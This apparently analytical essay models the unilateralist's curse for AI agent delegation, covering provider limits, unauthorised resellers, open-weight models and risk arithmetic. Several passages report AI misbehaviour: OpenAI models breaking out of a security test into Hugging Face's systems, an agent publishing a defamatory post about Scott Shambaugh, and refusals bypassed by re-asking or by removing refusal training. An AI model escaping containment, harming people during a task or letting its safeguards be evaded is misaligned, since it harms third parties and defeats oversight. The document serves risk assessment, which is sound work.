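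The rule also does little to counter the unilateralist's curse, although Anthropic may have good reasons for it unrelated to the curse. A person's location and a company's shareholders are weak evidence of how carefully anyone supervises an agent. If the rule removed 50 of the 500 deciders in the earlier example, and they were no more careless than the rest, the chance that at least one person made the mistake would fall only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

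### Unauthorised resale

Some sellers pass on access without the provider's permission. Huxiu puts the price of access from pools of shared or stolen accounts at between 5% and 30% of the official rate. These sellers don't apply for approval or check who their customers are, so OpenAI's approval process and Anthropic's ownership rule have little effect on them until the provider finds their accounts.

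*Real Money, Fake Models*, an academic audit that Huxiu summarises, compared official APIs with unofficial ones. The unofficial services performed up to 47.21% worse, and their safety behaviour varied unpredictably. In 45.83% of the tests that tried to identify a model from its answers, the result didn't match the model the seller claimed to offer.

Huxiu attributes the poor performance mainly to sellers rationing computing time and filtering the answers. That could explain some of it, but secretly substituting a cheaper model would explain the failed identity tests more directly, and the paper's title also suggests substitution. If sellers do this, their customers lose even the protection of Anthropic's training, which should remain on every other access route. Paul may think his agent is running on Claude when it is running on another model.

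The customer may not be deciding what the agent does, either. *Your Agent Is Mine*, which Huxiu also describes, tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency. These are small fractions of the total, but an agent that runs commands without review could carry out the malicious code within seconds. If Paul connected his agent to one of the nine, the seller could reach everyone who installs the shared library. That would be an attack rather than a case of the unilateralist's curse, but Paul's optimism about cheap access would have made it possible.

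Providers have published figures on mass account fraud, though mostly about model copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. According to *OpenAI, Google и Anthropic объединились, чтобы остановить кражу своих ИИ-технологий Китаем*, published by the Russian-language news site The Insider, the three companies created more than 24,000 accounts and exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude. That is roughly 670 messages per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

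OpenAI faced a similar campaign in July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. It started at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). That is about four requests per account, so anyone looking at a single account would have had little reason for suspicion. OpenAI later linked the activity to a group of more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped them completely by 28 July.

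Both cases show that one organisation can look like thousands of customers, so a provider can't count accounts to work out how many people are making delegation decisions. An account can stand for a whole company, as with Paul's employer, or for a tiny part of one operation. Providers have to look for connections between accounts, which they can sometimes do within days of a surge, as OpenAI did in July.

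Providers can also warn each other. OpenAI shared its findings with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and The Insider reports that Google and Anthropic exchange information there too. So far this cooperation mainly concerns copied models. If providers also shared information about people whose agents had harmed others, someone like the operator behind the Shambaugh post would find it harder to move to another provider, but one provider's mistakes would also spread to the others.

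None of these figures measures leakage, the share of delegation decisions that a provider's control doesn't reach. The audits counted services but not how much people use them, and the two campaigns involved training data, not agents working for ordinary users. Estimating leakage would require a provider to publish how much agent activity reaches its models by each route, and researchers to estimate the unauthorised part separately.

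The table sets out what you would find by following each route.

| Route | Who sets the agent's autonomy? | Whom can the provider identify? | Who can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own product | The provider by default; then the administrator or the user | The account holder | The provider or the organisation's administrator |
| Customer's own software on the API | The customer's developers, and its users if the developers let them | The customer; end users only through codes the customer chooses to send | The provider or the customer |
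| Cloud platform | Whoever makes or configures the agent software | The platform's customer, if the platform shares that information | The platform or the provider |
| Router or gateway | Whoever makes or configures the agent software | The router; its users only through codes it passes on | The router or the provider |
| Independent software such as OpenClaw, with the user's own key | The user | The holder of the key | Each provider, but only for its own models |
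| Unauthorised seller | The user, unless the seller tampers with the agent's commands | Whoever appears to hold the seller's accounts | The seller, or the provider once it finds the accounts |

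## How to account for open-weight models

Anthropic can shut down even a stolen account once it finds it, but no developer can cut off Paul's access to an open-weight model he has copied to his employer's servers. He has no account with the developer, and his requests never pass through its systems, so it can't check them or notice that his agent runs all night unwatched.

The download includes the developer's training, but Paul can change that too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers rarely needed to do so. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, and they got past this by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that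 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objecting when AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody has verified the figures, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Someone with enough data and computing power could presumably train the missing skills into the model.

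Publishing a model is itself subject to the unilateralist's curse, because one developer can do it alone and it affects everyone. Suppose six developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 26%. The developer can't recall the copies afterward, whereas a provider that wrongly releases a closed model can withdraw it.

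### Private copies and rented models

Many people use open-weight models through a host, which runs the model on its own computers and sells access much as a provider does. Moonshot AI was at first the only host for K3.1 Pro. In October it offered the model through its own apps and API, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. While Moonshot was the only host, it could have cut off any user.

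Amazon's Ergo, a model for programming and agents, has been available both as a download and through Amazon's Bedrock service since 1 December 2026. If Paul rents it through Bedrock, Amazon can set terms and close his account. But according to Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Cheap U.S. Contender in Amazon Ergo*, Amazon says it doesn't store Bedrock customers' inputs to Ergo or its outputs. Amazon might therefore have little evidence to review if someone complained about Paul's agent. If Amazon did close his account, Paul could download the same model or rent it elsewhere.

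Ergo's licence gives Amazon some influence over other hosts. It allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, but companies that sell access to AI models need a separate agreement if their group earns more than $20 million a year (IBTimes Australia, *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, 2026). Amazon could use these agreements to require monitoring or identity checks. However, small hosts would not need an agreement, and the licence is only a contract, so someone running a private copy can break it without Amazon finding out.

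Paul also chooses his agent software separately from the model. Ergo works with Claude Code and Codex, among other tools. If he connects it to Claude Code in Manual mode, he still gets Anthropic's permission prompts, although Anthropic no longer runs the model. He can turn them off as easily as before. Auto mode requires particular models, so it may not be available with Ergo. An assessment should therefore record the model, the host and the agent software separately.

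### How far open-weight models trail

Whether open-weight models undermine a limit on a capability depends on how soon they acquire that capability. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They combined many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

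This test favors open-weight models, because one can "catch up" while still scoring slightly lower. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They also note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, using a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind.

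A lag of three months can still leave a wide gap in ability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. IBTimes Australia reports scores of 46.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 38 for Ergo. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October so that most of it used private data, the gap between the best closed and best open models widened from 3 points to 12.

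The forum post *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measured how long an open model took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may come from the testing. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a host's technical faults can lower the scores.

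None of these estimates directly measures how well a model works unattended for hours, but AISI's tests come closest. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older than itself. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

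Results on other agent tasks vary. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on a test of work in a computer terminal. On a similar test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, while the leading closed model scored 63%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found lags of 4.8 and 6 months on a set of agent benchmarks. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

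For long unattended jobs, then, a lag of six to ten months seems more likely than four. Extrapolating a trend from these figures would be a mistake, because AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found the general lag had been growing since January of that year.

### What a delay is worth

The lag matters only for limits on a model's capabilities. Open-weight models can already publish a faulty update to a shared library. If Anthropic stopped Claude Code from ever publishing without approval, Paul could switch to Ergo the same afternoon. A limit on autonomy therefore doesn't delay a determined user, though it may still stop the many who wouldn't bother to switch.

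A limit on a new capability delays determined users until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, the delay lasts about four months from when the capability first appears in a closed model. If the provider adds the limit two months after releasing that model, only two months of delay remain.

The benefit of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and its provider gives only defenders access to that ability. Once defenders start, they can fix the software at 100 hospitals a month. The table shows how many hospitals are still exposed when an open-weight model can find the flaw too.

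| When defenders start | Four-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 600 | 0 |
| After two months | 800 | 0 |
| Never | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Defenders might spend two months applying for access and learning to use the model. That delay would halve the benefit if the lag is four months, but would still leave them ten months if the lag is twelve. If nobody fixes anything during the lag, the limit only postpones the harm.

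Some fixes spread quickly. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If Firefox's developers fix them and most people install the update within weeks, four months is more than enough time.

Encryption takes much longer to replace. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three US agencies said American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they expect these capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states, and they want companies to upgrade first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the call. An upgrade can't protect data that has already been copied, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade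 Encryption Systems* (2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

The calculation changes when the danger depends on having the best model. An attacker looking for unfixed flaws is at a disadvantage if defenders searched the same software months earlier with a better model. As long as defenders keep that lead and install the fixes, a limit can keep protecting people well after the first four months. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous however good the newest closed models become, so for that kind of harm the limit delays access once and then stops working.

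Measurements of the lag also cover only the past. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Political decisions could also lengthen the lag. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. These rules might discourage Chinese developers from publishing their most capable models.

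### What still holds users back

Running a large model privately takes a lot of hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to about four bits each, the weights alone would fill around 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal computer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly three times as large. The software is less of an obstacle, since Amazon's download page has a few lines of code for loading Ergo. But whoever runs the model also has to maintain it and protect the data that passes through it.

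Renting avoids most of this and often costs less than a closed model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So cost mainly deters people who want to avoid hosts as well as providers. *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that businesses accept the higher cost of running Ergo themselves to keep their data private. No provider's limits apply to their agents, but the businesses may still supervise them carefully.

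A weaker open-weight model can lead to fewer reckless decisions to leave an agent unsupervised, but more harm from each one. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* sometimes chooses a small open-weight model over Claude because its mistakes force close supervision, which helps the programmer keep understanding the code. Most people would hesitate to leave such an agent alone. But the person who most overrates it may do so anyway, and it will then make more mistakes than a more reliable agent would.

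There seems to be no published count of agents running on open-weight models. The nearest figure is for Fireworks, a company that hosts these models. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks processed over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This shows that people use open-weight models on a large scale, but it doesn't give the models' market share, because the two figures are months apart and OpenAI also serves customers through its own products.

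Token counts are also a poor measure of how much people use agents. Forty trillion tokens a day could mean 20 million agent sessions of two million tokens each, or 40 billion short exchanges of 1,000 tokens in which nobody delegated anything. Hosts could publish how much of their traffic comes from models using tools. Those figures would still omit private copies, so any estimate of this part of leakage should be a wide range.

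### Shops, airlines and banks that refuse agents

The businesses that agents deal with can also set limits, which apply whatever model an agent runs on. In October 2026 Infobae, drawing on reporting by The Verge, described a growing number of these limits. Delta Air Lines doesn't let AI assistants book tickets for users, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts. Amazon told Meta that Meta's assistant, Muse, was breaking Amazon's rules by continuing to visit its store.

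Banks have also tightened the rules for their own agents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several banks then investigated whether something similar could happen to them, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Some now limit how long an agent can work and what it can access, and keep passwords and activity records away from it. Banks also need to record whether a person approved each action.

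These restraints leave the decision to someone who would bear part of the harm. If an agent empties a customer's account, the bank may have to cover the loss, so it has more reason to be cautious than a company that earns money when people use agents more. The bank can also judge the specific action, while a model's provider has to write rules for millions of different tasks.

But each business protects only its own systems. JPMorgan's block doesn't protect a bank that lets agents in, and no similar block protected Scott Shambaugh from the agent that attacked him on its own blog. The operators of the service that distributes Paul's library could help its users by requiring a person to confirm every release. This would stop his agent from publishing on its own, whether it ran on Claude or a private copy of Ergo, unless he had also given it the means to confirm.

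A site also has to recognise an agent before it can refuse one. Many sites rely on systems built to catch fraudulent bots, which some agents trigger by accident. Banks are still studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's login. Stricter checks would make websites more tedious for people too.

Commercial interests make it harder to tell which refusals protect customers. An agent can cause trouble for a shop by buying the wrong item, but also by ignoring its advertisements and finding a lower price elsewhere. Yelp admits agents whose makers pay for its data. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over automated shopping, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to see its advertisements. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop, an appeals court reversed the order in August, and Amazon has since amended its claim.

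Open-weight models reduce dependence on a few firms, but paid access and private agreements may also bring it back. Meta has agreements that let Muse buy from Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Paul can run Ergo on his employer's servers without anyone's permission, but he is unlikely to get an agreement with Walmart.

### Whether to publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer correct mistakes for every user. When Anthropic discovers an attack that gets past its classifier, it can strengthen the classifier for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can respond to a similar weakness by releasing a better version, but people can keep using the old one. They can also run it without monitoring, which leaves victims and investigators with less evidence.

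Open-weight models make users less dependent on the judgement of a few companies. AISI, which stresses the risks, also lists the benefits: customers can keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, nobody can change or retire it without their agreement, and researchers can study its inner workings. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

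Those benefits matter most when a provider gets something wrong. If OpenAI mistakenly refuses to help Lena confirm a flaw in a widely used library, she can try an open-weight model, and the library's users may get a fix sooner. If investors from an unsupported region buy Paul's employer and it loses access to Claude, the company can keep its agents running on Ergo. An open-weight model can thus counter the reverse form of the curse. This independence is limited because few developers can afford to train such large models, and any of them could stop publishing new ones.

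The case for publication is strong when a model adds little to what people can already do, or when its mistakes mostly hurt its own users. It is weak when one misuse could harm many people and defenders need years to prepare. In cases between these extremes, a developer could delay publication. In the hospital example, if developers that were already four months behind waited another six before publishing, defenders who started immediately would have time to fix all 1,000 hospitals. But every developer with a comparable model would have to wait, because a single early release would end the delay.

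## How to calculate how much of the curse remains

Even if a provider stops 99% of users from letting their agents do something harmful, there may still be a good chance that somebody does it. That chance depends on how likely each remaining user is to make the mistake. The basic formula takes this likelihood, *p*, as given. Bostrom and colleagues derive it from how harmful the action is and how much people's estimates of the harm vary.

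### Where the error rate comes from

Let *V* be the true value of an action to everyone it affects, so that *V* is negative if the action is harmful. Nobody can observe *V* directly. Each decider forms an estimate that is off by a random amount, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. A decider then goes wrong only if he errs on the optimistic side by more than the size of the harm, |*V*|. The chance that at least one of *n* deciders does so is

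1 − Φ(|*V*|/σ)^*n*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations.

If the harm is twice the typical error (*V* = −2σ), Φ is 0.977 and a single decider mistakenly acts 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is 10.9% with five deciders and 90% with 100. The table also includes a milder harm and a more serious one.

| True value of the action | 1 decider | 5 deciders | 100 deciders |
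|---|---|---|---|
| −1σ | 15.9% | 57.8% | almost 100% |
| −2σ | 2.3% | 10.9% | 90.0% |
| −3σ | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.6% |

The curse is therefore worst for actions that are somewhat harmful and hard to judge. When an action is plainly terrible, only a very large group is likely to include someone who thinks it is acceptable. But some terrible actions are also hard to judge. Armstrong points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. This makes σ larger in the formula, so even a severe harm can look acceptable to somebody.

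Adding more deciders always raises the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action. That chance approaches 100% if deciders' errors can be as large as the harm, as Bostrom and colleagues prove in the 2013 version of their paper on the curse.

Having many deciders helps when the action is good. Suppose letting an agent publish an urgent security fix is worth +1σ. A single decider would wrongly refuse 15.9% of the time, but five deciders would all refuse only about once in 10,000 cases. A central limit that prevents bad releases can therefore also block good ones that some user would have allowed.

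### One million users and one limit

The following calculation shows how these pieces combine. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- One million people can each let an agent do something that seriously harms others.
- Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly allowing it in a given year. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a harm about 4.3 times the typical error, so nearly everyone can see that the action is bad.
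- People err independently of one another.
- A control completely prevents the harm among the people it reaches.

Without any control, you would expect 10 harmful grants of autonomy a year, and at least one is almost certain (99.995%).

Now suppose the providers impose a fixed limit that applies to a random 99% of these people. The other 10,000 use open-weight models, unauthorised sellers or some other route. Together they make an average of 0.1 harmful grants a year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 9.5%.

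A default does less. If a random 25% of people leave it, 2.5 harmful grants remain and the chance of at least one is 92%. (The figure resembles Anthropic's finding that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, but sessions are not people.)

The default removes three quarters of the expected harm but barely reduces the chance that some harm occurs. To lower that chance to 5%, a limit would have to cover all but about 5,100 of the million people.

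With these numbers, the chance of at least one harmful grant is approximately

1 − *e*^(−10 × *L* × *R*)

where *L* is leakage, measured here as a share of people, *R* is how many times as likely the people outside the control are to err as the average person, and *e* is about 2.718. The 10 is the number of harmful grants expected without a control. An assessor with better figures can substitute them.

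The assumption that the control works perfectly is optimistic for a classifier. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. If a classifier missed 11% of the harmful grants here too, an average of about 1.1 would get through from the people it covers, compared with 0.1 from the people it doesn't. The chance of at least one getting through would be about 70%. The provider would then do better to improve the classifier than to try to cover the last 1% of users.

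### Who ends up outside the limit

People rarely end up outside a limit at random. A programmer who thinks his agent could safely publish code he hasn't read has more reason to look for a way around the limit than one who wouldn't allow it anyway. The limit may therefore fail to stop the people who most overrate the action.

Suppose the 10,000 people outside the limit are ten times as reckless as the average person. They would make one harmful grant a year on average, instead of 0.1. The limit would still remove 90% of the expected harm, but the chance of at least one harmful grant in a year would rise from 9.5% to 63%.

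Because errors this large are rare, a small difference in judgement is enough to make the people outside ten times as likely as other people to make one. This happens if their estimates vary about 15% more widely than other people's, or if their errors are no more scattered but they are too optimistic by about half of σ.

This effect has an upper limit. If there are ten harmful grants in total, a random 1% of people would account for 0.1 of them on average, and the most dangerous 1% could account for all ten, so *R* cannot exceed 100 for a group of that size. The limit falls as the group outside gets larger. A quarter of all users can be at most four times as reckless as the average.

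The people outside a provider's limits may also be more careful than average. Some companies build their own agent software because they want two people to approve every release. If the people outside are half as reckless as the average, the expected number of remaining harmful grants is 0.05, and the chance of at least one falls to 4.9%. Experienced Claude Code users skip approval more often but also interrupt the agent more, so it isn't obvious that people who leave a default are careless.

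This affects how an assessor should judge efforts to close loopholes. Suppose a random 10% of people are outside a limit, which leaves one harmful grant a year. The provider then makes the workaround more tedious, and only 1% remain outside. If those who gave up were mostly careful people with little at stake, and those who stayed are ten times as likely as the average person to make a harmful grant, the provider has cut leakage by nine tenths but there is still one harmful grant a year.

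### When firms make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that providers always forbid what they should. If five firms instead each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly permitting the harmful action, the chance that at least one does so is 22.6%.

The chance of avoiding harm from both this and leakage is the product of the chances of avoiding each. If a random 1% of people are outside the limit, that is 0.774 × 0.905, or 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of harm. If the 1% are reckless, the chance of harm is 72%.

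This calculation assumes that every wrong permission causes harm, which slightly overstates the risk. If each firm has 200,000 of the users, a firm that permits the action can expect two harmful grants, with a 14% chance of none. Accounting for that chance lowers the firms' risk from 22.6% to about 20%. But users who want the permission can switch to a firm that offers it, which would raise the figure again.

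The table also gives the expected number of harmful grants, because the two measures can lead to different verdicts on the same control.

| Assumed arrangement | Expected harmful grants a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | almost 100% |
| Default that a random 25% leave | 2.5 | 92% |
| Fixed limit, random 1% outside | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Fixed limit, reckless 1% outside | 1 | 63% |
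| Random 1% outside, and five fallible firms | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reckless 1% outside, and five fallible firms | 1.45 | 72% |

If each harmful grant leads to one defamatory post, like the one about Scott Shambaugh, the arrangement in the last row is a large improvement because it spares more than eight in ten victims. But if a single grant is enough to release something that nobody can take back, such as the rabbits in Australia, disaster is still more likely than not under that arrangement.

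The firms' mistakes also cause harm in clusters. In most years no firm wrongly permits the action, but a firm that does exposes all its customers at once. A single firm serving everyone would have only a 5% chance of error, but that error could lead to ten harmful grants. Insurers and emergency services might find ten incidents in one year harder to handle than one a year for ten years.

The way firms combine their judgements matters more than how many there are. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote does well in their model because a single overoptimistic member can't decide the outcome. If the five firms permitted the action only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of wrongly permitting it would fall from 22.6% to 0.12%. With the random 1% still outside, the total would be 9.6%, nearly all of it from leakage. But a beneficial action would also need three firms'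 consent, and the protection weakens if the firms tend to make the same mistakes.

### When people make the same mistakes

Multiplying chances together is valid only if people err independently. Suppose 100 maintainers face an action with a value of −2σ, and each copies their agent's settings from one of five online guides. The five guides' writers then effectively make the decision, so the chance that somebody acts is 10.9% instead of 90%. Giving the decision to one equally competent judge would lower that chance by about 9 percentage points, compared with 88 if the maintainers had judged independently. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case in which most of a population repeats one guru's opinion, so a headcount wrongly suggests a broad consensus.

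More often, people's errors are partly shared and partly their own. If the errors in the 100 maintainers' estimates have a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 23.5%. This is between the figures for full independence and for a single decider.

There is a tempting shortcut that gives the wrong answer here. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculate an effective number of independent forecasters as

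*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, this gives 1.4. Putting 1.4 into the curse formula would suggest a risk of 3.2%, about a seventh of the true figure. The shortcut describes how much a group's *average* improves as it grows, while the curse depends on its most optimistic member. Adding people who mostly agree does little for the average, but each of them still has some private error that may be large enough.

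Correlation also leaves the expected number of harmful grants unchanged. Suppose the million users follow 100 guides, with 10,000 users each, and each guide has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of wrongly recommending the harmful setting. At least one guide does so in only 0.1% of years, but 10,000 people then follow it, so the average is still ten harmful grants a year.

Centralising can make a disaster more likely if users already share their errors. If five firms each have a 5% error rate and err independently, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one permits the action. About 26,000 independent users, each with a 1 in 100,000 error rate, produce the same chance. If the judgements of a million users amount to fewer than 26,000 independent ones, the firms are more likely than the users to permit the action, even before counting leakage. This comparison depends heavily on both assumed error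 rates, but it shows why the number of accounts is a poor estimate of the number of independent deciders.

No published study seems to have measured how much users' errors overlap when they decide what to delegate. One possible source of overlap is that people ask chatbots what is safe. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. People who consult different companies' chatbots may therefore get much the same bad advice.

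They may not follow it, though. Spiro found no clear evidence that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also better forecasters than the models Spiro tested, so they have less reason to defer to a model than a programmer choosing a permission mode for the first time has.

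Overlap between firms is more plausible because their classifiers are themselves AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one in three expected by chance. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between small models from different families and about 0.7 between copies of the same model. They attribute much of the similarity to training on people's preferences among answers.

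If the five firms always made the same errors, the chance that at least one wrongly permits the action would fall from 22.6% to 5%. But whenever one firm wrongly permitted it, all five would, so users would have no stricter provider to choose. A majority vote would also wrongly permit it 5% of the time instead of 0.12%.

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, so these correlations need careful interpretation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and that ignoring difficulty can make models look more dependent than they are. The curse calculation already accounts for difficulty through *V* and σ, so an assessor who takes a correlation from a mixture of easy and hard tasks would count some of the effect of difficulty twice.

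### Would sensible users hold back anyway?

The model assumes that people act whenever an action looks good to them. Critics reply that rational people who know about the curse would already make the meta-rationality correction. They would reason that if nobody else has acted, the others probably saw a problem, and so they would trust their own favourable impressions less.

Bostrom and colleagues agree, and calculate how much caution this requires. They assume that the true values of actions vary around zero with the same standard deviation, σ, as people's errors in estimating them. A person deciding alone should then act on any estimate above zero, but two deciders should each act only on estimates above 0.54σ, and four only on estimates above 1σ.

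In a simpler example, half of all proposed actions are good, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. Fifteen people can act, and they consider a harmful action as bad as a missed opportunity. If everyone with a favourable impression acts, 98.7% of harmful actions go ahead. The best rule they can all follow without communicating is for each person with a favourable impression to act randomly, with a probability of about 15%. Then 43% of harmful actions and 82% of good ones go ahead.

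The critics are right that the risk need not approach certainty. In this example, it levels off at about 42% as more people are able to act. That is still higher than the 25% risk from a single person following their own impression, or the less than 2% risk from a majority vote among the fifteen. If people count the harm as twice as bad as the missed benefit, they hold back more, so the harmful action happens 19% of the time, but a good one happens only 48% of the time.

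The reply implies that if users adjusted perfectly, a provider limit that cut their number from a million to 10,000 would hardly lower the risk in this example, because each remaining user would see less reason to hold back. A limit would help mainly if it left the decision to one judge or to a group that voted.

Real users would have to know a great deal to behave like this. Paul would have to recognise the situation, estimate how many others share it, judge how reliable they are, and believe that they are following the same rule. If he thought they would hold back regardless of what they believed, he could learn nothing from their inaction and would have only his own impression to go on.

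He would also have to care as much about strangers as about his own time. Bostrom and colleagues treat self-interest as a separate reason for bad decisions, and it would remain even if everyone understood the curse.

An assessor should be able to test whether users make this adjustment by comparing similar projects. If they do, maintainers should be less willing to let an agent publish unsupervised when many people can publish than when only one or two can. If there is no such difference, the assessor shouldn't lower the estimated risk on the grounds that users are sensible.

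### The data an assessor would need

Some of the inputs are public, though usually in a form that doesn't quite fit the calculation.

| Input | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deciders | Samples of users of particular products | Totals for each route, including private copies of open-weight models |
| Leakage | Share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed | Share of people, and use outside the provider's own software |
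| Recklessness of those outside | Harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged | Harm per session, inside and outside the control |
| Firms' errors | Test results for some classifiers | How often firms permit something and later have to forbid it |
| Shared errors | Tests of AI models on questions with known answers | Whether users, or firms, make the same delegation mistakes |

Providers have more of this data than they publish. Anthropic has studied how people work in Claude Code using about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, with a method designed to protect their privacy. So it can evidently connect sessions to the people who run them, and could report what share of people bypass approval. That share could be very different from the share of sessions. If people who bypass approval each run five times as many sessions as other users, a quarter of sessions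 would come from about 6% of users. An assessor should use the share of people when the risk lies in who chooses a setting, and the share of sessions when every session adds risk.

Even this much data would be too little to measure a rare harm directly. At the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000, 235,000 people would be expected to make two or three harmful grants in a year, with roughly a one in ten chance of none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a provider would have to follow about 300,000 people for a year and find no case. It would also have to hear about harms to strangers, who may not know which company's model was involved.

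Near misses are more common than actual harms, and an assessor could learn more from them. A provider could count how often a classifier blocks actions that would have affected outsiders, then compare users who later turned the checks off with those who kept them on. This would give a rough value for *R*, since both groups' earlier behaviour would be on record. Anthropic's published approval rates can't be used to estimate *R* because they don't separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

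To measure leakage from a default, an assessor has to know what the default is, and for many products they can't find out. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reviewed 30 AI products from 18 companies and found that only 40% of the privacy-related settings and actions had documentation of their default state. The audit concerned privacy, so permission modes may be better documented.

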